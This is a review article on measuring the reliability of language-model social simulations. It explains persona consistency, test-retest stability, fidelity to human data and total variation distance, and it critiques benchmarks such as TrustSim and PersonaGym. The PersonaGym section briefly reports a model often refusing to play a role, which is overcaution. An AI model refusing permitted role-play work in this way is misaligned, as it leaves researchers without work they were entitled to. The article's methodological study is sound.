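# Measuring the Reliability of Social Simulations Run on Language Models

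## What LLM social simulations are and what reliability means

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In an LLM social simulation, a researcher uses the model to produce the answers or behaviour of people in a given situation, such as how a voter would choose, how a patient would reply to a therapist, or how a pupil would get a sum wrong. The researcher then treats the output as evidence, or at least a hint, about what real people of that kind would say or do.

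Researchers simulated people by computer before language models existed. In agent-based modelling, they write rules for how artificial people act and then let many of them interact. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews how LLMs now replace or supplement those rules. This makes simulations more flexible, because a model can respond to almost any situation described in words. But when a simulated person gives an odd answer, there is no written rule to inspect, so confidence has to come from testing the answers.

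In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American surveys. They called the resulting artificial respondents a "silicon sample", which became the usual name for the survey version of the method. More recently, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, ask whether silicon samples can mimic human respondents in polls before the 2026 US midterms, and Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discusses simulated focus groups for political campaigns.

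### From a prompt to a result

The prompt is the text the researcher gives the model. It contains a persona, which describes the person the model is to play, and a situation, which usually ends in a question. A persona can range from one sentence to the transcript of a two-hour interview. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 122 papers on role-playing models and sorted the contents of personas into six categories: demographic details, beliefs and values, psychological traits, skills, past activity and social relationships.

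To simulate a voter, Argyle and colleagues wrote a few first-person sentences stating the voter's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. The text stopped where an answer belonged, and GPT-3 completed it. In one task, GPT-3 had to supply four words describing a party's supporters.

Simulated patients need more instruction. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) built 30 patients who speak aloud for a graduate course in psychotherapy. One of their prompts describes a 35-year-old American man who feels abandoned after the holidays, is not talking to his parents and has no interest in making peace. It then instructs the model to reply in one to three sentences, meet suggestions with scepticism and show little insight into the man's problems. Without rules like these, a model trained to be helpful might well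 play a patient who welcomes every piece of advice.

In education, Chen and colleagues found that researchers have simulated both teachers and learners. A trainee teacher could, for example, practise with a simulated twelve-year-old who thinks 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4.

The trainee therapist or teacher reads the answers singly, as a conversation. A pollster pools them. Argyle and colleagues set out the arithmetic: if *b* stands for a persona and *V* for a vote, then

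P(V) = Σ P(V | b) × P(b), summed over all personas.

Suppose half the electorate fits persona A, for whom the model votes for the incumbent 80% of the time, and half fits persona B, for whom it does so 30% of the time. The pooled estimate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 55%. Taking the personas from a representative survey corrects the mix of people, even though the internet text used to train the model over-represents some groups. It does not correct P(V | b), so the estimate's accuracy still depends on whether the model answers as people with each background do. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that a thousand replies from one model are not equivalent to replies from a thousand independent people, and that researchers who analyse them as if they were will get confidence intervals that are too narrow.

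### The models, and why the same prompt can give different answers

A base model has been trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant. This further training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. It may also include preference tuning, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. These steps matter for simulation because a good assistant does not behave like the public. Lin notes that training on human ratings can push a model towards agreement and socially desirable answers, and a simulated respondent may then show both tendencies in a survey.

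Randomness enters when the model generates text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs are nearly identical, while at higher temperatures they differ.

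### What "reliability" covers

Suppose a town council is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre, and a researcher has a model play a 55-year-old shopkeeper there. People who ask whether this simulation is reliable may be asking about any of four properties.

Persona consistency is agreement between the model's answers and the persona it was given. A model simulating a shopkeeper can express worry about deliveries but should not describe a past career in nursing. Researchers call it persona drift when the answers gradually depart from the persona during a conversation.

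Internal consistency means that the model's answers agree with each other, whether or not they fit the persona. The answers are inconsistent if the shopkeeper opposes the charge in one reply and plans to vote for it two questions later.

Then there is stability: the answer should survive a second asking, and it should survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone.

Fidelity is agreement between simulated behaviour and the recorded behaviour of real people, in this case shopkeepers. A researcher can check the other properties with only the model and some prompts, but checking fidelity requires human data, which cost money and may not exist. This is probably part of why consistency checks are appealing.

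The literature does not distinguish these terms consistently. Chen and colleagues use "internal consistency" to mean persona consistency as defined above, the match between a persona and its behaviour. Psychologists use the phrase more narrowly, to mean that answers to questionnaire items measuring the same trait correlate with each other.

Psychology also has names for these two kinds of stability. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same person takes the same test on separate occasions, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between differently worded versions of a test. Both rest on a simple model in which an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and random error E (X = T + E), which Suchecki and Florès (2026) recall in *Answering the persona, not the person*, their study of simulated survey respondents. A large E makes scores vary from one occasion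 to the next and hides real relationships. Lin explains that the correlation between a measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a questionnaire with a test-retest reliability of 0.40 can show a correlation of at most about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome.

When a model runs at temperature 0, its test-retest reliability is close to perfect because the researcher has turned off random sampling, so a high score is little evidence about the simulated person. Rewording the question is a better test at this setting because it can still change the answer.

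### Consistent and wrong

A simulation can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about what most people in a group think. In the shopkeeper example, the researcher asks the model about the charge a hundred times, in ten wordings. The simulated shopkeeper opposes it every time, for reasons that suit a shopkeeper and never contradict one another. The council then surveys a hundred real shopkeepers of about the same age and finds that 60 favour the charge, because they expect quieter streets to bring in more people on foot.

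More repetition would not have exposed the mistake, because repeating a question averages out E, the random error, but does not reduce systematic error. Lin calls such scores "reproducible yet invalid".

Simulations of real surveys can also give consistent results that don't match human answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's account of its own members' work, describes a survey on plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran in three weekly waves, with human samples and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The best simulation method reproduced its own results about as well as the human samples reproduced theirs, with average pass rates of 0.86 and 0.87. But average agreement between simulated and human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions.

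A simulation can also be too consistent. Real people change their minds, misread questions and forget what they said. Lin cites a well-validated personality inventory whose test-retest reliability over eight weeks is between 0.76 and 0.84, which is good for a questionnaire but well short of 1. For this reason, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, compare a model's self-consistency with people's and count any excess as a defect. The problem is clearest in medicine, where *DemMA (2026)*, which presents a simulator of dementia patients, points out that earlier patient simulators aim for persona consistency and so under-represent the repetition and contradictory memories that come with the disease.

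The right amount of variation depends on what the repeated answers represent. Near-unanimity may be realistic if the hundred replies represent one shopkeeper asked a hundred times. If they represent a hundred different shopkeepers who share a description, the replies should split 60 to 40, and unanimity is an error. Suchecki and Florès observe that evaluations of silicon samples tacitly adopt the second reading by treating the model as a respondent drawn at random from everyone who matches the persona. Studies that don't say which reading they intend are hard to interpret.

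### Putting a number on the gap

A response distribution is the set of shares in which a group, or one person asked many times, would choose each answer. The usual measure of the gap between two of them is the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose answer *i*, and qᵢ is the share of simulated respondents who do. The result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Say that 70% of all residents of the town oppose the charge and 30% favour it, while the pooled simulation gives 90% and 10%. Then

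TVD = ½ (|0.70 − 0.90| + |0.30 − 0.10|) = ½ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20.

This means 20 of every 100 simulated residents would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. SimBench, a benchmark that compares simulated answers with human survey data, uses this distance.

TVD ignores the order of the options, so on a five-point scale a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts the same as a shift to "strongly disagree". For numerical answers, Chidichimo and colleagues instead use a distance that accounts for how far answers move along the scale. TVD also compares only totals, so a simulation could score a perfect 0 while giving the wrong answer for 60 residents out of 100. This would happen if it reproduced the 70/30 split exactly but turned all 30 supporters into opponents and 30 of the opponents into supporters.

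Free conversation has no fixed answer choices to count. Researchers can ask people to grade the replies, but many instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, because it is faster and cheaper. TrustSim, a benchmark of scripted scenarios, uses one. Chen and colleagues caution that an LLM judge's grades may not match those of human readers, so the judge itself needs checking.

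### What depends on the answer

The standard a simulation must meet depends on its use. Taillandier and colleagues see value in role-play and serious games, where users mostly need a plausible character. They accept exploratory work if it meets certain conditions, such as the patterns holding when the researcher rewords the prompts. They regard precise forecasts, such as detailed election predictions from an unconstrained model, as unsupported by current methods. In their view, believable dialogue is no substitute for evidence. Even a practice patient can matter more than it seems to. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses (2026)*, on testing AI systems that conduct psychiatric interviews, treats the simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument because its replies determine what evidence the interviewer can obtain.

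Simulated figures are already reported as public opinion. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a statistic that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The number came from Aaru, a start-up that questions AI-generated personas, but the article did not at first say so (New Statesman, 2026). *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* (Tangermann) reports that Axios later added a note identifying Aaru as an AI simulation firm. The omission was a failure of disclosure and does not show whether the statistic was accurate.

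*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Cui and colleagues re-ran 156 published experiments with simulated participants. Some of the original effects were not statistically significant, meaning the human data did not clearly distinguish them from chance. The simulation produced significant results for up to 83% of those effects, depending on the model. A researcher who had run only the simulation, using the model with the highest rate, would in most of these cases have reported an effect that the human data did not support.

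## Scripted scenarios with an expected answer: the TrustSim benchmark

One way to check persona consistency is to put the simulated person in a situation where the researcher can say beforehand how that person ought to respond. A grader then compares the model's answer with the expected one. *Social Science Meets LLMs* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea across the social sciences. Its benchmark, TrustSim, has 740 items in ten subjects, whereas earlier tests had mostly covered one aspect of a simulation, such as the character's knowledge or political values. The paper, published in October 2024, reported results for 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B, and also used the items to train models with a method called AdaORPO. Newer models have since replaced all 14, so the individual scores are out of date, but researchers still build benchmarks in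 much the same way.

### The six parts of an item

Huang and colleagues illustrate the format with a high-school student in an international class whose English is weak. The item has six parts:

1. The scenario sets out the situation. All courses are in English, and the student, afraid of exposing his shortcomings, asks no questions in class and understands less and less.
2. The system prompt, an instruction the model receives before any question, tells the model to be this student and repeats the weak English and the fear of asking.
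3. The questions come as a pair. The self-report question offers two options: seek help and join study groups, or cope alone even if the results are poor. The open-ended question asks what the student would do to adapt and improve.
4. The evaluation trait names what the item tests, in this case academic difficulty caused by problems of cultural adaptation.
5. The explanation gives the expected answer. The student might feel inferior or shy and choose not to seek help, and the academic problems would then get worse.
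6. The dimension is the subject area, here educational studies.

The example's system prompt describes a high-school student, while the open-ended question and the explanation refer to a university. A bigger problem is that the system prompt already mentions the fear of asking questions, so a model can pass largely by restating its instructions. Also, according to the explanation, such a student only *might* avoid asking for help, but the answer key treats this behavior as required.

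Huang and colleagues pair the questions because earlier work had found that a model may choose "extraverted" on a personality test and then talk like an introvert. They describe the pair as a check on whether a character's thoughts match its behaviour. Both answers are still only statements, because the simulated student says what he would do but is not observed doing it.

### Writing and reviewing the items

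Huang and colleagues reviewed published LLM simulations, then chose the ten subjects: psychology, sociology, economics, political science, history and linguistics, communication studies, organisational behaviour, ethics and moral psychology, educational studies, and law. The subjects have an average of 74 items each.

Eight PhD students built the items in three steps. They first brainstormed with language models to list characters for each subject (teachers, students and principals for education) and situations drawn from the research literature. The main guideline at this stage was that the persona had to change the answer noticeably, because an item can't show how well a model plays a persona if the model would give the same answer without it.

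Next, the students wrote each character's description and scenario by hand, using books and papers on social simulation. The descriptions draw on seven attributes: personal characteristics, knowledge, culture, values, historical period, capability and social status. For example, a fifth-grader with no special interest in mathematics should be unable to solve calculus problems. A Japanese pupil who has just started English should write with a small vocabulary and perhaps some grammatical errors. A scribe in ancient Egypt should be unwilling to teach common people, because scribes regarded writing as sacred.

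In the last step, GPT-4o polished the wording, and four of the eight students reviewed each item. They checked that the character was distinctive, that the two questions belonged together and that the expected answer was right. An expected answer counted as valid only if all four agreed on it. A "just" judge was not distinctive enough, since people expect judges to be fair, so a corrupt judge made a better item.

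### The judge and the two metrics

GPT-4o also served as the LLM judge. For each answer, it received the persona, the scenario, the question and the explanation. It was instructed to be as strict as possible and to analyse the answer before returning a verdict of satisfied or not satisfied. It also rated open-ended answers from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding), and only a complete match could receive a 5.

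In one item, the model plays a 50-year-old psychologist with narcissistic tendencies who has to explain how he handles colleagues' differing opinions. Mistral-7B's psychologist admitted to dismissing other people's ideas but then promised to keep an open mind, and GPT-4o rated the answer 1. In GPT-4o-mini's answer, which got a 4, the psychologist listened to colleagues, picked their arguments apart and remarked that many of them lacked his depth of understanding.

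Huang and colleagues compute two numbers from the verdicts. The satisfaction rate is the share of answers that the judge finds in line with the expected answer. They first define it as the share of items on which both answers pass, but their results give a separate rate for each type of question, and the figures below are those rates. The inconsistency rate is the share of items on which only one of the two answers passes.

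The inconsistency rate is easy to misread. Suppose a model answers 100 items, passes both questions on 60 of them and fails both on the other 40:

| | Open-ended answer passes | Open-ended answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report answer passes | 60 | 0 |
| Self-report answer fails | 0 | 40 |

Suppose a model falls out of character on 40 of 100 items and fails both questions on each of them. Its satisfaction rate is 60% for each type of question, and its inconsistency rate is 0 because the two verdicts never differ. A second model passes both questions on 90 items and exactly one question on the other 10, so its inconsistency rate is 10%. On this metric, the second model looks worse than the first.

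The metric also compares only the verdicts, not the content of the answers. If the simulated student responds to the first question by joining a study group and to the second by saying that lessons in English give him no trouble, both answers fail. The item then counts as consistent, although the answers contradict each other.

Arithmetic ties the two metrics together. Let *a* be the share of items on which both answers pass, *b* the share on which only the self-report answer passes, and *c* the share on which only the open-ended answer passes. Then

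self-report satisfaction S = a + b

open-ended satisfaction O = a + c

inconsistency rate I = b + c

The inconsistency rate, I = b + c, is at least as large as the gap between the two satisfaction rates, |S − O| = |b − c|. Every inconsistent item contains a failure, so the inconsistency rate also cannot exceed the sum of the two failure rates, (1 − S) + (1 − O). Llama-3.1-70B fails about 6% of the questions of each type, so its inconsistency rate can be at most about 12%. Most of the high consistency that Huang and colleagues praise in this model therefore follows from its high satisfaction rates.

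### Scores by model and by subject

The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for each model. The Arena score comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

| Model | Arena score | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Self-report satisfaction | Open-ended satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 1,304 | 4.36 | 87.8% | 92.1% |
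| Llama-3-70B | 1,206 | 4.36 | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,248 | 4.30 | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 1,268 | 4.25 | 88.0% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1,338 | 4.24 | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 1,264 | 4.24 | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,314 | 4.16 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude-3-opus | 1,248 | 4.15 | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1,187 | 4.14 | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,182 | 4.11 | 88.1% | 86.0% |
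| GLM-4 | 1,207 | 4.08 | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 1,251 | 3.88 | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,072 | 3.83 | 66.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,107 | 3.77 | 55.4% | 63.5% |

Most models did well by these measures. Mean ratings ran from 3.77 to 4.36 on a scale where 4 means "good". Pass rates varied more, from 55% for GPT-3.5-turbo on self-report questions to 94% for Llama-3.1-70B. The self-report questions offer two options, so a model choosing at random would pass about half of them, only slightly fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

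GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Mistral models also had inconsistency rates near or above 30%. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that these models often change their answer when the question changes form. But some disagreement is expected with pass rates this low. If a model's two verdicts on an item were independent, the satisfaction rates in the table would imply disagreement on 42% to 49% of items for these three models. So their paired answers are probably related to some extent, but not closely.

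Ratings varied much less by subject than by model. Averaged over the 14 models, they ranged only from 4.03 in organisational behaviour to 4.22 in sociology. The low average in organisational behaviour is due in large part to Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and GLM-4, which scored about 3.5 there, while Gemini-1.5-pro scored 4.41. The similar averages across subjects do not establish that models simulate people equally well in all ten fields, because the students who wrote the expected answers also set the difficulty in each field.

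Small differences in pass rate deserve little weight. A pass rate of 85% has a 95% sampling margin of about ±2.6 percentage points on 740 items, and about ±8 points on the roughly 74 items in a single subject. Huang and colleagues remark that GPT-4o has lower satisfaction rates than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on both types of question, but the difference on open-ended questions is 0.03 percentage points, less than one item in 740.

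### Simulation and general ability

Huang and colleagues also conclude from individual cases that a model's simulation rating is not strongly correlated with its general ability. Llama-3-70B ranks only tenth of the 14 models by Arena score but ties for first place in simulation, ahead of GPT-4o, which has the highest Arena score. Their comparison of two Claude models does not support this conclusion. They describe Claude-3-opus as the best Claude model and note that Claude-3.5-sonnet beats it at simulation, but Claude-3.5-sonnet also has the higher Arena score in their table.

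A rank correlation uses all 14 models at once. Rank the models by Arena score and again by mean rating, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For the 14 models, the squared differences in rank (Σd²) sum to 186, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 1,116/2,730, or about 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Huang and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the published table.

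A correlation of 0.59 is moderate, so "not strongly correlated" is a fair description as long as it isn't taken to mean "unrelated". The estimate is also very imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.85. Leaving out Llama-3-70B alone raises the correlation to 0.74.

The same calculation with satisfaction rates gives weaker correlations, 0.40 for open-ended questions and 0.25 for self-report, possibly because the judge's instructions tie the 1-to-5 rating to the overall quality of the response. A generally capable model may therefore earn points for good writing, which has little effect on a choice between two options. SimBench's human survey data allow a better test of the link.

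### Where the expected answers come from

TrustSim's expected answers about students with weak English record what eight PhD students thought such people would say. Nobody put the questions to real students with weak English. The four reviewers of each item came from the same eight PhD students. To guard against error, Huang and colleagues required the PhD students to read the relevant literature, had reviewers skip items they could not verify, and required unanimity. These checks probably removed many bad items, but four colleagues who have read the same books can share a mistake. Human data are sometimes impossible to collect, as with an Egyptian scribe.

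Scoring against a single expected answer also favors models that give the same answer every time, even where real people who fit the description would differ, as the shopkeepers did. Suppose that 70% of students like the one in the example would struggle on alone and 30% would join a study group. A model that reproduced this split would have a satisfaction rate of 70%, while a model whose students always struggled on alone would score 100%.

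Some of the expected answers may be stereotypes. As an example of social status, Huang and colleagues state that a rich man would never pocket $100 he found on the ground. Whether rich people are more honest about small sums is an empirical question, and a social scientist might run a simulation to explore it. A model graded against this answer would lose marks for including the occasional rich man who keeps the money. Their example of historical period is that a child in the middle of China's Cultural Revolution should have no expectation of going to school, but the schools that closed in 1966 began to reopen within a few years.

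Another item has the model play a New York stockbroker in 1928. GLM-4's answer was excited but included some worry about people buying shares with borrowed money. GPT-4o rated it 3, on the grounds that the expected answer was unreserved optimism and that the doubts reflected modern hindsight. The doubts may have come from hindsight, but some brokers in 1928 must have had them too, and the scoring gives no credit for simulating one of those brokers.

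The guideline that a persona must noticeably change the answer makes stereotypes more likely, because the easiest way to satisfy it is to choose a strong trait and expect its most obvious consequence. The guideline is still sensible, since an item that any persona would pass doesn't test whether the model can simulate a particular one. Stereotyping is less of a concern for items about ability. For example, expecting a child who has never learned calculus to be unable to do it doesn't depend on a generalization about children.

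There is evidence that models take the same shortcut. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models trade a single stock over 102 trading days while playing an overconfident, a loss-averse or a herd-following investor. Each day the model received the price, the news and the result of its previous decision, and chose to buy, hold or sell. When Gemini-2.5-Flash traded Tesla shares as the overconfident investor, with no worked example in the prompt, it bought on all 102 days in all five runs. Its behaviour was perfectly stable and easy to distinguish from that of the other personas, but it had reduced overconfidence to one move, repeated whatever happened in the market. Wang and colleagues call this "stereotyped policy reduction". The model would pass any scripted scenario in which the overconfident investor is expected to buy.

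The opposite failure also occurred. When GPT-5.4-mini played the same overconfident investor, its returns varied widely between runs, although the persona and market data were identical. Wang and colleagues tested only three textbook types of investor, with five runs per condition, so their results provide little evidence of how often either failure occurs elsewhere.

Two further features of TrustSim limit what its scores can show. First, GPT-4o helped write the items and graded the answers, including its own. It did not obviously favour itself, since it came tenth of 14 on self-report satisfaction, but detecting a subtler bias would require a second judge. Second, the items are single-turn, so the exchange ends after the model answers one question. Huang and colleagues chose this format to keep the test simple, and they acknowledge that models sometimes lose their persona in longer interactions.

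### SimulateBench and PersonaGym

Tests of this kind existed before TrustSim, and two benchmarks from the same period obtain their expected answers differently. *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presented SimulateBench, which uses 65 characters from four television series, including *The Simpsons* and *Friends*. The model receives a character profile averaging about 3,300 tokens and answers multiple-choice questions about the character's personal details, social roles and relationships. GPT-4 drafted the 8,400 questions, and the researchers worked out the correct answers from the profiles by hand. This makes the answer key much easier to check than TrustSim's, but the benchmark tests whether a model can use a profile more than whether it can predict behaviour.

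Every question includes the option that there is not enough information to answer. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy of the ten models, 77%. When the profile contained the answer, GPT-4 was right 97% to 100% of the time. When it did not, accuracy was 47% for personal details, 59% for social roles and only 6% for relationships. Xiao and colleagues call answers invented in these cases "simulation hallucination". In their example, GPT-3.5, playing Homer Simpson, said he was Christian, although the profile did not mention his religion. They suspect that the model inferred this from his ethnicity. The answer may equally have come from the series, in which Homer goes to church.

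Using famous characters creates that ambiguity. Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) object in *PersonaArena* that a model may have memorised such characters rather than reasoned about them, and that fictional people are often exaggerated. Good results with Homer Simpson therefore may not carry over to ordinary people.

Xiao and colleagues also changed one detail of a profile at a time, such as the character's age or surname, and measured how much a model's accuracy varied across the versions. They divided the standard deviation of the accuracy scores by their mean, so a lower ratio means a steadier model. When the character's age changed, LongChat-7B-32K had a mean accuracy of 0.398 and a standard deviation of 0.047, which gives a ratio of 0.118. The ratio for GPT-4 was about 0.01. Vicuna-7B-16K was among the steadiest models in the test, with a ratio of 0.006, but its mean accuracy was 0.457,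 so it gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses LLM judges instead of a fixed answer key. GPT-4o generated 200 personas, picked suitable settings for each from a list of 150, and wrote ten questions per persona for each of five tasks, 10,000 in all. The tasks test what the persona would do, how it would justify an action, how it speaks, whether its answers fit its stated attributes, and whether the model avoids toxic replies to provocative questions. Two judges, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-70b, scored the answers from 1 to 5, guided by sample answers that a language model had written for every possible score on every question.

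The overall scores of the ten models ranged from 3.64 to 4.51. GPT-4.1 scored 4.49, the same as the much smaller LLaMA-3-8b. Claude 3 Haiku came last, mainly because it often refused to play a role. Samuel and colleagues conclude that greater size and capability do not guarantee better role-play, which is close to TrustSim's conclusion. However, their overall score also rewards avoiding toxicity, so a model that played an abusive character politely would gain marks for that, even if it lost marks on other criteria.

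People who graded a sample of the answers mostly ranked them much as the LLM judges did, but this doesn't rule out the stereotype objection, because the same stereotype may influence both. For example, both the judges and the people gave LLaMA-2-13b 4.5 for playing a 36-year-old Australian environmental lawyer. Samuel and colleagues attribute the high score to its mention of indigenous peoples and its Australian colloquialisms, though real Australian lawyers presumably use much less of this in court. They also warn that creating personas can reinforce stereotypes through caricature.

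### Scenario tests of newer models

Scenario benchmarks from 2026 include far more capable models, and the best of them also address some of TrustSim's weaknesses. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what the simulated person does rather than what that person claims. The model receives a profile with hundreds of attributes, and the task never mentions the attribute being tested. In one example, a model simulating a vegan has to choose a meal. It makes this choice in a questionnaire, in a chat with an assistant who keeps suggesting fish and other animal products, on a mock restaurant website and in a desktop application. On the website, a program checks whether everything in the final order is plant-based. Programs carry out 78.5% of the benchmark's checks, and an LLM judge assesses only free text.

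TrustSim has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Gemini 3.8 Flash fully passed 84.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. When a scenario existed in all four settings, models passed all four versions between 37.9% and 64.3% of the time, depending on the model. A lower rate is expected here, because a model that passed each setting 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all four only 52% of the time. The best models may therefore perform fairly uniformly across settings.

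The vegan example is harder to criticize as stereotyping than the example of the rich man with $100, because avoiding meat is part of what "vegan" means. But the expected answer is still a rule, and some self-described vegans surely lapse. Coverage is also uneven, with interests accounting for 1,404 of the 2,460 tasks and professional traits for six.

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the problem of easy expected answers. It has 11 characters, each with 1,000 written memories. Ten of them are very high or very low on one of the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure. All the characters face the same 64 situations, and experts settled on a fitting response for each character in each situation. The model has to pick a given character's response from four options, and the three wrong options are other characters' responses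 to the same situation. In one question, the characters make the same complaint in all four options and differ only in how they make it, so picking a generally sensible response doesn't help.

The model receives the character's occupation and a selection of memories but no description of their personality. Without the memories, all 16 models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, so they could not infer the answers from the options alone. With the memories, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 64.9%. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it also received the personality description, which TrustSim supplies from the start. A large part of the difficulty is therefore inferring the character's personality from the memories.

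Accuracy, averaged across models and three ways of retrieving memories, was 57.9% for the highly conscientious character and 28.1% for the one with very low conscientiousness. This fits Lin's concern that training on human ratings pushes models towards socially desirable answers, but one character of each kind is weak evidence.

Four psychology undergraduates answered 150 of the questions with the same information and averaged 80.8%, compared with 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their score shows that readers can often agree on what suits a character, which is a useful standard for persona consistency. It does not establish what a real person with that history would have done. Peng and colleagues say that reference answers based on observed human behaviour would strengthen the benchmark.

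## Asking the same question in different wordings

Most scenario tests ask each question in only one wording, so a model may pass an item that it would fail in another wording. To measure the effect of wording, researchers keep the persona and the question's meaning fixed, change one surface feature, and count how often the answer stays the same. This method needs no answer key or human data. TrustSim's paired questions are a partial version of it, but picking one of two options and describing a plan are different tasks, so disagreements between the two answers are hard to interpret.

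Suppose a researcher asks the simulated shopkeeper for a view on the charge and offers four options: (A) strongly oppose, (B) oppose, (C) support, (D) strongly support. Without changing the meaning, the researcher can:

- list the options in reverse order
- label them 1 to 4 instead of A to D
- reword the question, or add typing errors
- write the persona as "I am a shopkeeper" instead of "You are a shopkeeper"
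- leave the prompt alone and change only the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random draws

Changing only the seed shows how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same, which gives a baseline for the other changes. After reordering the options, the researcher has to score the content of the answer, not its letter. If the order is reversed, a shopkeeper who answers "A" both times has switched from strongly opposing the charge to strongly supporting it.

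### Scoring the answers

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, score each question by the share of its variants that received the most common answer:

C = (number of variants with the most common answer) / (number of variants)

If the shopkeeper answers ten variants with seven "oppose", two "strongly oppose" and one "support", C is 0.7. The score ignores how far apart the answers are, so a shopkeeper who splits evenly between "oppose" and "strongly oppose" gets 0.5, while one who strongly opposes the charge seven times and strongly supports it three times gets a higher score, 0.7.

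Kamal and colleagues compared objective questions, which have a correct answer, with belief-style questions, which ask for opinions or values. The objective questions came from sets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The belief-style ones came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They ran instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen at temperature 0 and without a persona.

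| What changed | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout of the prompt | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Belief-style questions got less consistent answers than questions with a correct answer under every type of change. Reordering the options reduced consistency by far the most, to a mean of 0.407 across both types of question. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a correct answer constrains the model, but that a model asked for an opinion may use the wording or the order as a cue.

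The scores for reordering look too low, though. A model's consistency on a question is at least as high as the share of the question's variants it answers correctly. A mean consistency of 0.485 on objective questions therefore implies that the models' mean accuracy was at most 48.5% when the options were reordered. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) reports accuracies of 63% for Llama-3.1-8B and 68% for Qwen2.5-7B on questions drawn partly from MMLU.

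Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, so they may have tested much smaller models. They may also have scored some reordered answers by letter. They describe translating relabelled answers back to the original options, but do not clearly describe doing so for reordered belief-style questions. Without this step, a model that gave the same opinion every time would look very inconsistent. Other studies confirm that order matters, but the 0.407 figure is a poor estimate of how much it matters.

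### Moving an option to the end of the list

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, 25 times in each wording. They compared how often each model chose the same option when it was listed first and when it was listed last. All nine models chose it more often when it was last. The increase was 2,027% for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 21 times as often, and between 5% and 189% for the other eight models.

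The figure for Llama-3.1-8B is so high partly because the model rarely chose the first option in the original order. Each model gave at most 1,550 answers per wording (62 × 25), so Llama-3.1-8B can have chosen that option no more than 72 times, or under 5% of the time.

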